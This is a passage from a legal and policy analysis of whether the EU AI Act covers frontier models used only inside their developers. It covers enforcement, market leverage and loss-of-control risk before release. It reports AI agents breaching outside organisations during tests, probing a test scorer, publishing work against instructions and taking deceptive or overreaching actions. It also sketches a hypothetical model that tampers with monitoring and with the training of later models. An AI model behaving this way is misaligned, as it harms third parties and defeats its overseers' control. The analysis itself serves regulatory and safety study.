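Article 2(8) probably matters more for the incidents of 2026, since they happened during testing. Pistillo reads it as exempting only work done before any deployment, internal or external. That would exempt M's pre-training, which began in January, and perhaps its early checkpoints. The exemption would end by 1 June, when staff start using M for everyday work, at least if some of them are in the EU. On this view, the formal tests in August are not exempt, because M is already in service by then.

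A developer would instead say that M remains under development until release, and that trying it on real coding tasks during those months is part of testing it. Both descriptions may be accurate, which is why the exclusion is so hard to apply.

### The Commission's interpretation

The European Commission interprets the Act more broadly than a cautious reading of its articles would suggest. According to its page about the guidelines, placing a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of natural persons in the Union. Under Recital 97, the model duties do not apply to internal processes that meet neither condition, and the Commission infers that they apply when either is met. This doesn't strictly follow, because a use outside the exemption may still not count as placing the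 model on the market.

The two-week duty to notify the Commission in Article 52 applies to a "provider", which Article 3(3) defines as somebody who develops a system or model and also places it on the market or puts the system into service. The duty can seem to need no sale because the last possible date for notification of M is 22 January, 297 days before the EU release.

The Commission's page supports either view. In one passage, providers must notify when they are developing a systemic-risk model, and in another they must notify about models "to be placed on the EU market". If the second wording is right, the duty depends on the developer's plans. A company that does not decide until September to sell M in Europe could say that it had nothing to notify in January.

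The Commission publicly claims that the Act covers the whole life of a model. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties start with the large pre-training run, as the 2025 guidelines also say, and last until the model is retired. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has begun to act on this view. She told the Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first formal requests for information covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). Asking this makes most sense for models in testing or internal use, so it presupposes that the Act covers conduct before release.

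The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, went further. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, he said that the EU can enforce the law against any provider, "starting from the testing phase", if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. South Korea's law has a test based on effects within the country, but Article 2 of the AI Act depends on where somebody supplies or uses a system, a model or an output. Regnier may have meant companies that already sell models in the EU. That claim is easier to defend, but the Act would then apply because of the earlier sales rather than the effects on the market.

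Regnier was responding for the Commission to four members of the European Parliament who had argued that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the negotiations on the Act, so his opinion deserves some weight. But a negotiator's later account of a law does not bind a court, and the four were also arguing for new liability rules. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not yet agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that its developer is still testing.

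The AI Office was already examining whether the Act covers internal use in October. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, and that this raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Constantin cites lawyers who think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

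The companies could answer the Commission's questions without conceding that the Act covers internal use. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models to check their compliance, and both companies are providers because of the models they already sell.

The Commission has applied its view to at least one other testing incident. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about the incident. So the Commission appears to believe that the duty to report serious incidents can cover events during testing, though a court could disagree.

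### The Code of Practice

The Code is more explicit about internal use than the Act. Pistillo cites four of its measures. Under Measure 1.2, companies that sign the Code commit to assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle. Under Measure 4.2, they commit to proceeding with developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the company itself, so M's developer would have to make this judgement before its own staff rely on M in June.

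The other two measures concern the Model Report, the document about a model that a company sends to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ. For M, that description should show whether staff had a version without the usual refusals. Under Measure 7.3, the company outlines its development plans for the next six months and mentions any other AI models it intends to use for this work. The Code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

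These commitments are useful, and most large Western developers have made them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains all of these measures, and Meta has not signed.

The Code exists to help providers comply with the Act, however, so it cannot extend the Act to models that the Act leaves out. Pistillo therefore separates the question of what a developer must do before releasing a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model that the developer never releases. On the first question, both the Code and Article 55 of the Act support duties during development, but the Code does not settle the second.

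### The law applied to four cases

The answers depend a lot on what the developer does in Europe. In the table, N is a successor that the developer builds using M.

| Case | Position of M under the Act |
|---|---|
| The developer later sells M in the EU | Settled that the duties apply after the sale; arguable before it |
| The developer never sells M, but staff in the EU use it or it runs on servers there | Arguable, with a stronger case for staff than for servers |
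| Staff use M only in the US, to build N, and the developer sells N in the EU | Arguable but weak; settled that the Act covers N |
| Staff use M only in the US, with no link to the EU | Outside |

**A model later sold in the EU.** From 15 November, M's developer has the full duties of a provider, which nobody seriously disputes. The Commission's view that those duties also cover the earlier months is well supported, because Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The AI Office could therefore ask in December what safeguards M had in June. It is less certain whether the Office could demand the same information in June, when it would be relying on a sale that hadn't happened yet and might never happen. A developer that notified the Commission in January would find it harder to claim that M had never been covered.

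The work of the engineers in Dublin fits the words "own use in the Union" quite naturally, which strengthens the argument that the Act covers a model used in the EU but never sold. Recital 97 then connects the system they use to the model inside it. The developer's best replies are that Article 2(1)(a) requires models to be placed on the market and that its model, M, is still under development. A court could reasonably decide either way, though it would be strange if a company could run its most capable model in a European office without any of the Act's duties for models.

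The location of the servers is a weaker basis for applying the Act. If model M runs in a Swedish data centre and every user is in California, the argument works only if "own use in the Union" refers to the place where the computation happens. The *Blue Guide* refers to use by the end user, who in this example is in California.

A developer might use one model, M, only in the US to build another, N, for sale in the EU. The Act covers N once it is sold there, and the AI Office can learn something about M through N. N's risk assessment must address risks from its development, which should include the possibility that M tampered with its training. If the developer has signed the Code, it must also describe its plans to use other models in N's further development. None of this separately requires the developer to contain M. If M copied itself onto outside computers without affecting N, an assessment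 of N might not cover it.

To cover M directly, the AI Office could use the Commission's test for internal processes, because M's work may well be essential for providing N to customers. It could also argue that N is M's output and that Europeans use it. Both arguments are difficult. Article 3(9) still requires M to be available on the Union market, and a whole new model is very different from the predictions and recommendations in Recital 12. Pistillo's example, in which staff in the EU use research results, is close to this case, but those staff use what the system itself produced.

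Developers already use their models this way. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on the company's Gemini models, has helped make the training of those models more efficient.

If a model M is used only in the US and has no link to the EU, no point in Article 2(1) applies. Recital 97's statement about systemic risk cannot extend the territorial scope that the articles define. If M escaped and attacked a hospital in Lyon, a lawyer might argue that its output was now used in the Union, but the hospital would be harmed by the output rather than using it. Even if that argument succeeded, the Act would cover M only after the attack.

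A developer could move M from the second case to the fourth by closing the Dublin accounts and renting servers elsewhere, but it could leave the first or third case only by giving up the European sales of M or N.

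## The argument that a large market can impose conditions on conduct abroad

Supporters of market leverage argue that a regulator needs no authority over a laboratory in California if it can make European sales depend on how the company runs that laboratory. The EU could write such a condition explicitly into a new law, which would make the disputes over recitals matter much less. The condition's success would depend on whether European sales are worth more to the developer than the cost of complying, and on whether officials in Brussels could verify compliance.

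### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the phrase "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread abroad without a treaty. A foreign company changes its product to suit European law, finds one version cheaper to make than two, and ends up following European law everywhere. In her 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford gives five conditions for this:

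- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The regulator chooses stricter rules than other countries do.
- The target of the rules can't easily move away. Bradford calls such targets inelastic. Consumers are the usual example, because few people emigrate to buy a product.
- Companies can't cheaply follow different rules in different markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

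One AI example is Anthropic's watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text that its Claude models write. Anthropic applies it worldwide and explicitly linked that decision to the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. The firm suspects that computing costs also played a part, since running a separate version of a model for each region takes a lot of computing power. This would be an example of non-divisibility. The firm calls the overall evidence for a Brussels effect in AI mixed. South Korea's law and a Brazilian bill resemble the Act in places, but the US federal government, Britain and China prefer lighter rules.

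Internal conduct is also non-divisible, but this helps the EU less. A company can't contain M for Europeans only, so if it isolates M's servers properly, people inside and outside Europe get the same protection. But the watermark spread because one version was cheaper than two, and good containment brings no similar saving. A company saves money everywhere by isolating M badly, and European customers may notice no difference in M's successor, N. The EU would therefore have to demand containment explicitly, and the developer would have to pay to change its whole operation to keep one market.

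### Duties on the developer

The simplest way to demand it is to place the duty on the company. Under a developer-level duty, a company that sells any general-purpose model in the EU would have to contain, monitor and report on every large model it trains or uses, wherever the model runs. M would fall under the rule in January if the company already had an older model on sale in Europe, even if it never meant to sell M.

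Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a related proposal for American law in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggested tying duties to features of the company, such as its spending on AI research, instead of to the compute used to train a particular model. This approach would appeal to a foreign regulator because a developer couldn't escape the duties by cancelling one launch and would have to withdraw all its products from that market.

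A developer could try to split into a research company that owns M and sells nothing, and a sales company that sells N. The law would have to treat both as one developer. EU law already does something similar for AI systems. Mondaq explains that the AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same company or corporate group.

A developer-level duty also gives both the developer and the EU more to lose. If the EU's only serious penalty for mishandling M is to block all of the developer's products, European hospitals and banks could lose tools that have nothing wrong with them.

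### Drug factories and cleared forests

Governments already use access to their markets to influence conduct in other countries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories in India and China that make medicines for Americans. It cannot force its way in, but factory owners admit its inspectors because they want American customers. Under a 2012 US law, a drug counts as adulterated if its factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection, so the FDA can stop the drug at the border even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

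This is close to what a regulator would need for M, since inspectors look at how a foreign company behaves and not only at what it ships. But the FDA's experience shows two weaknesses. Its inspectors need visas, which China held up until Vice President Joe Biden raised the matter in Beijing in 2013. The FDA may also lack alternative suppliers. In late 2022 its inspectors found serious failures, including shredded records, at an Indian plant owned by Intas, which supplied about half of America's cisplatin, a common cancer drug. Intas halted production, hospitals ran short, and the FDA allowed imports of a Chinese version that it had never approved.

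The EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood. Importers must show that the goods did not come from land deforested after 2020 and supply the coordinates of the plots. Officials can compare the coordinates with satellite images without leaving Europe. They could not check M this way, because satellite images cannot show what permissions a model has inside a data centre. Trading partners and European industry have also strongly resisted the rule, and the EU postponed it in 2024 and again in 2025.

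In both precedents, the regulated conduct produces the good being sold. The FDA inspects the plant that makes the pills, and the deforestation rule covers the land where the coffee was grown. Neither rule covers all of a company's operations. A drug maker may run a second plant, which the FDA never inspects, to supply Indian customers. A soya trader can send beans from old fields to Rotterdam and beans from freshly cleared land to a country that has no such rule.

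M, an unreleased model, is linked to the European market if staff use it to build N and the developer sells N there, because M is then part of how N is made. The deforestation rule is the better comparison here. It makes the sale of coffee in the EU depend on whether forest was cleared to grow it, even though the clearing does not harm the person who drinks the coffee. In the same way, the EU could refuse N because the developer had contained M badly, even if N itself was harmless.

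The link fails if M does not contribute to anything the company sells. This may be rare for a model in everyday use, since a company's best model will usually write some code for its products. It is more likely during testing, because a model that breaks out of a test in its first week has not yet contributed to any product. Several of the 2026 incidents began in tests.

A regulator can also set conditions on conduct that has no link to its own market, as banking law has done. After the international bank BCCI collapsed, a 1991 American law generally let foreign banks enter only if their home authorities supervised their operations worldwide. That condition covers the whole bank, including branches that never deal with an American. But it relies on the home government, so a European version for AI would depend on Washington choosing to supervise American developers. The EU's 2024 directive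 on corporate due diligence doesn't depend on a home supervisor. It applies to large foreign companies based on their European turnover and covers their own operations abroad, but the EU agreed to narrow it before companies had to comply.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Act's present enforcement powers centre on models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use four articles against the providers of general-purpose models:

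| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information needed to check compliance |
| 92 | Test a model, with access through an interface or to source code, if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply or reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

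The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Large developers can be fined up to 3% of turnover for breaking the underlying rules, ignoring a request or refusing access to a model.

None of these articles lets officials search a developer's offices. Article 75a of the Act does provide for inspections and interviews, but Mondaq describes this as a power over AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. The coding tool around M might be such a system, if the Act covers it at all. An inspector in California would still need the company's consent to enter, much as the FDA's inspectors do in India.

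The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, but Mondaq puts the copyright group at more than thirty. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The AI Office also sent instructions on how outside evaluations should work.

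Constantin writes, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. On 6 November, the office sent both companies further questions about that year's incidents. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since.

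All the companies had answered the August requests by then, which is modest evidence that the leverage works. But answering letters takes little effort, and the answers may be incomplete. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission received incident reports but lacked an overall view, and sometimes learned of incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, even if the threat of losing the market makes them more honest. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which Mätzler mentions, and this might help more with M than another questionnaire.

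Officials may also be reluctant to use these powers before something goes wrong. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market. If that is the policy, the Commission would investigate M's containment only after it had failed. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen has also said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but a developer that kept the system off the market could still use it internally.

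The New Indian Express reports that the AI Office has about 125 staff. An EU official told AFP, the newspaper's source, that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

### When a developer would stay

Suppose the EU adopts a developer-level duty. Let P be the developer's yearly profit from the EU, and K the yearly cost of extra containment, monitoring and inspections. Let L be the profit that the company loses worldwide for each week that the duty delays its work, and w the number of weeks lost in a year. Complying is better than leaving if

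P > K + wL

so the longest delay that the developer will accept is

w* = (P − K) / L

The following figures are invented. The developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and earns 15% of it in the EU. It keeps half of that EU revenue after the cost of serving customers there, so P is €3 billion. K is €300 million and L is €150 million. The break-even delay is then (3,000 − 300) / 150, or 18 weeks a year.

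In M's timetable, formal testing takes about five weeks, from 1 August to the limited release on 6 September. If the EU required that testing before M could start AI research in June, and this delayed the developer's later work by five weeks, compliance would cost €1.05 billion and the developer would stay in the EU market. If the EU instead banned M from AI research until its European release, the developer would lose 21 weeks, which would cost €3.45 billion and lead it to leave.

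The answer changes a lot with the size of the market and the cost of delay:

| Yearly profit from the market | Break-even if a week costs €150m | Break-even if a week costs €600m |
|---|---|---|
| €6bn (the EU and several partners) | 38 weeks | 9.5 weeks |
| €3bn (the EU) | 18 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| €1bn (a medium-sized market) | 4.7 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| €300m (a small market) | 0 weeks | 0 weeks |

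A small country acting alone can barely get the developer to spend €300 million on containment here, and it can get nothing more. Several countries with the same rule do much better, because the developer pays to contain M once and keeps access to all their markets.

The weekly cost of delay, L, is the hardest number to estimate. A company that fears losing the lead to a rival may put it very high. If it believes that the first developer to automate AI research will win everything, it would consider no consumer market worth a month's delay. The rule would also delay rivals that sell in Europe, which lowers L, but not in a race against a company with no European customers.

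Besides complying or leaving, the developer could stay and break the rule. Its turnover is €40 billion, so the largest fine under Article 101 is €1.2 billion. If the developer were certain it would receive that fine, it would comply with a delay of up to six weeks, since containment costs €300 million and each week of delay costs €150 million ((1,200 − 300) / 150 = 6). If it saw only a one-in-four chance of the fine, the expected penalty would be €300 million. This equals the cost of containment, so any delay would make breaking the rule cheaper than complying.

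A ban adds much more. With the same one-in-four chance of detection, a fine plus the loss of a year's European profit would cost the developer €1.05 billion on average, enough to make it accept five weeks. Under these assumptions, the EU gets most of its leverage over M from its power to restrict sales under Article 93. The calculation assumes that the EU would carry out the ban, and the official who spoke to AFP gave developers some reason to doubt that.

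### Evidence from refusals and withdrawals

Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice is a poor test of this calculation, because Meta gave up no European sales by refusing and the Act applies to it anyway. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

A better example of exit is Meta's decision in 2024 to withhold its image-reading Llama models from the EU, which it blamed on unpredictable regulation. Meta kept its social networks and other AI products there. Companies can leave a market one product at a time, so a rule that covers a single model may drive that model out without putting much pressure on the company. Slaughter and May expect some providers to respond to the AI Act in a similar way, by delaying or withholding features or whole products.

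In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. These changes were cheap and did not affect the company's research schedule. The case suggests that even a medium-sized market can obtain product changes, but it gives little evidence about whether such a market could delay M by five weeks.

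The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview is closer to the problem of M. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. By May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative.

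The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August, so this doesn't prove that the EU can't make developers cooperate. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman, Regnier, avoided the question. Neither company had to do anything, so the difference between them mainly reflects their own choices. OpenAI may have wanted goodwill in Brussels, or favourable comparisons with its rival.

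In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Negotiations over the terms took months, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), and American export restrictions interrupted them. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The newer Mythos 5.1 already existed, but ENISA did not get access to it, and reportedly neither did Britain's institute. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

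The Commission had its enforcement powers by then, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" for the access, and no public account suggests that the Commission used Article 92 to get it. The new powers may still have encouraged Anthropic to grant it. The EU obtained access for a cybersecurity agency to a model that was no longer Anthropic's latest. For M, that would be like gaining access in December to the version that staff had used in June.

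### The American directive of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, the version for general customers, and Mythos 5, the restricted version, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it thought the evidence was far too thin to justify a recall.

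Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Dragos and Cisco, two American companies, kept access to the preview version while the US order cut off ENISA.

The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions after 18 days, in a letter of 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) lists three conditions that Anthropic accepted in return: to look for and fix security risks in its frontier models, to report malicious activity to the government immediately, and to coordinate with the government on safety protocols and release procedures for all current and future models.

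In the best real example of the mechanism that supporters of market leverage have in mind, a government blocked the sale of two Anthropic products and got promises about the company's other models, including ones that did not exist yet. But this was Anthropic's home government, which can do much more to the company than close a market. Its order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted use inside the company from the first day. The EU has never shown that it can restrict internal use at a laboratory in California.

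The shutdown also showed what a European ban would do to Europeans. French research minister Philippe Baptiste warned during those weeks that a foreign "kill switch" threatened work in mathematics and other sciences, IO+ reports. If Brussels itself blocked a leading model, the same laboratories would lose the same tools, and developers know this. The EU's threat would be more credible if European users had good alternatives. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) describes a proposed EU law on cloud computing and AI, intended to prevent access to important AI from depending on foreign states, but the law will not help for some time.

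A duty on the developer would have remained more effective under the directive than a duty tied to Fable 5 alone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. Anthropic would therefore still have had revenue to lose if it breached a condition that applied to the whole company.

Even so, the American government could have prevented Anthropic from complying. An EU official testing Fable 5 under Article 92 would normally be a foreign national, so if the AI Office had held its powers in June and demanded access, Anthropic would have had to break an American order or risk a European fine. Under the break-even formula, a developer complies if the European market is worth more than the cost of changing its conduct, but it does not have that choice when its own government forbids the change.

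## How much loss-of-control risk arises before release

Whether a duty on developers is worth its cost depends partly on how much of the danger from a model like M arises before anyone outside the company can use it. Nobody has measured this directly. The available evidence consists of arguments about how harm could start, some dates showing how long companies keep models to themselves, statistics the companies compile about their own research, and the incidents of 2026.

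### How harm could spread from inside a company

The simplest route starts with an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself. Suppose the developer gives M a hard problem in June. M gets stuck, keeps trying, and ends up on a computer it had no permission to use, which could be in any country. This requires persistence but not a long-term plan.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has looked for this behaviour inside the companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the results, agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term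 power.

Somebody could also steal M. *AI Behind Closed Doors* names foreign governments, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves, along with employees who abuse their access, though it leaves theft out of its main analysis. Theft is a human act, so it isn't itself a loss of control, but it could lead to one if the thief ran a copy without safeguards or monitoring and then couldn't stop it. The risk begins with M's first usable checkpoint on 15 March. Release changes this risk very little if the weights stay on the developer's servers, but publishing the weights removes the need to steal them.

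Finally, M could pass its flaws to N, the successor it helps to build. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a hypothetical system with the broad goal of improving AI research. It starts by cutting training costs to a third, which impresses its developers, and they give it more computing power and more freedom. Then it runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Each success it achieves by getting around an obstacle reinforces that behaviour, and eventually it may tamper with monitoring and with the training of later models. This scenario relies on the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

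Anthropic's April 2026 risk update assesses the risk that a model will use its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. But elaborate versions of this scenario require skills that current models seem to lack. METR found agents much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary than at engineering.

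A model trained on data that another model generated may also pick up that model's flaws, even if neither model is scheming and nobody intended it. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff use Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 to generate data.

Harm of this last kind would mostly reach other countries through N's customers. It would begin before M is released but do its damage after N is released, so an estimate of the risk that arises "before release" could include or exclude it. A product rule has the best chance of helping with this kind of harm, because the rule can require the developer to test N.

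### How far internal models run ahead

Most published figures for how long developers have models before release come from the developers themselves. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. *AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that OpenAI kept its speech model, Voice Engine, internal for more than a year, and that an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

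In a more recent case, the wait for public release looks shorter. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company would soon offer everyone models with comparable cybersecurity skills, although it had earlier called the technology too dangerous for the general public. Fable 5 was available to general customers by 12 June, so the wait was about two months from the announcement, plus however long Anthropic had used Mythos before April.

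Even the date when internal deployment begins is unclear. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* quotes Anthropic's statement that it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, with uptake growing over time. A two-month gap between internal use and release could be three months if counted from an earlier snapshot.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it has no current plans to offer Model 2 externally, although staff use it "heavily" for coding and agentic work and it brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. The improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Model 2 is therefore better evidence than GPT-6.1 Astra that developers put models to serious work without planning to sell them. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

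*AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that companies will more often keep their best models for internal use, for two reasons. A model that can replace scarce AI researchers may earn its developer more by doing research than by being sold. A company that believes it is in a winner-takes-all race may also prefer not to let competitors study its best model. So far the pressure to sell seems to have been stronger, since even Mythos-level models reached ordinary customers within months.

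An average lead can also be misleading because the lead can vary over time. For example, a developer might finish a new model every three months and release each one after two months of internal use. Its staff would then have a better model than its customers for two months in every three, and the same model for the rest. Those two months are also when the newest model is least familiar.

How much capability a developer gains in two months depends on the pace of research. In an example from *AI Behind Closed Doors*, AI algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, meaning that developers need a third of the computation to reach the same performance. Then a developer uses a model for AI research and the yearly gain becomes ninefold, so a year's normal progress takes six months. At the faster rate, a two-month lead is worth a 44% gain in efficiency (9^(1/6) ≈ 1.44) instead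 of 20% (3^(1/6) ≈ 1.20), a change that outsiders would miss if they tracked only the length of the lead.

### How much research the models do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI research and development a company's own models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of this work at Anthropic as of August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic made the measurement itself and used its own models for the ratings, so the figure could partly reflect how Claude judges work by Claude.

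Anthropic's figures on code need similar care. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Amodei had already claimed about 90% for the period before 2026, so either the two figures measure different things or one of them is imprecise. The August risk report says only a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also said in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast. That is less than the doubling assumed in the ninefold example.

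AI can write most of the code for a research project without doubling the project's speed. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time, and choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results take the rest. If AI did all the coding instantly, the project would still take 60% as long as before, so it would run only 1.67 times as fast.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

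Existing outside checks are partial. METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies it visited, and that they could complete projects that would take humans days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR saw unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim, which doesn't mean the risk was high.

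### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, according to the company's technical report and Fortune's coverage in August.

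On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

The third case did less damage and is better documented. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. In an internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model published them in a public GitHub repository instead. On another occasion, it tried to obtain other systems'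 private solutions to a problem. OpenAI paused the model's internal use, added evaluations and monitoring, and later restored limited access.

| Incident | What the models reached | Release status | Who found out, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Another company's systems | An internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it on 20 July |
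| Anthropic's breaches, from April | Three outside organisations | By July, Opus 4.7 was public, Mythos 5 was restricted and the third model was internal | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |
| OpenAI's long-running model, before 20 July | A public code repository | Internal only | OpenAI noticed during monitored use and told the public on 20 July |

The GitHub episode shows how quickly an unreleased model's work can spread. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other participants in the public contest had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing at the time. The post contained a better way to train a small language model, so the leak did no obvious harm.

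OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to the long-running model. On the same day, it concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Both can be true, because the first concerns the redeployed model's work for staff and the attack began in a cyber test. But the statement doesn't mention Hugging Face, so someone who read only that would have had too favorable an impression of the company's agents that week.

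The incidents strengthen the premise that a model can escape human direction before release. They also show that harm can reach uninvolved organisations, and the breach of Australia's Medicare database shows that it can reach a country without a frontier developer. It is less clear whether the incidents count as a loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), a campaign group's newsletter, calls the Hugging Face attack a loss-of-control incident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a finer scale based on severity and persistence, which runs from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. The 2026 cases belong towards the lower end because people regained control each time.

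Release status explains little about Anthropic's breaches, which involved a public model, a restricted one and an internal one, all in the company's own evaluations. The common factor was what the developer asked the models to do, and a developer can run the same dangerous test on a public model. A rule limited to unreleased models would therefore miss some of this risk, which a duty on the developer would cover.

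### The case that release matters more

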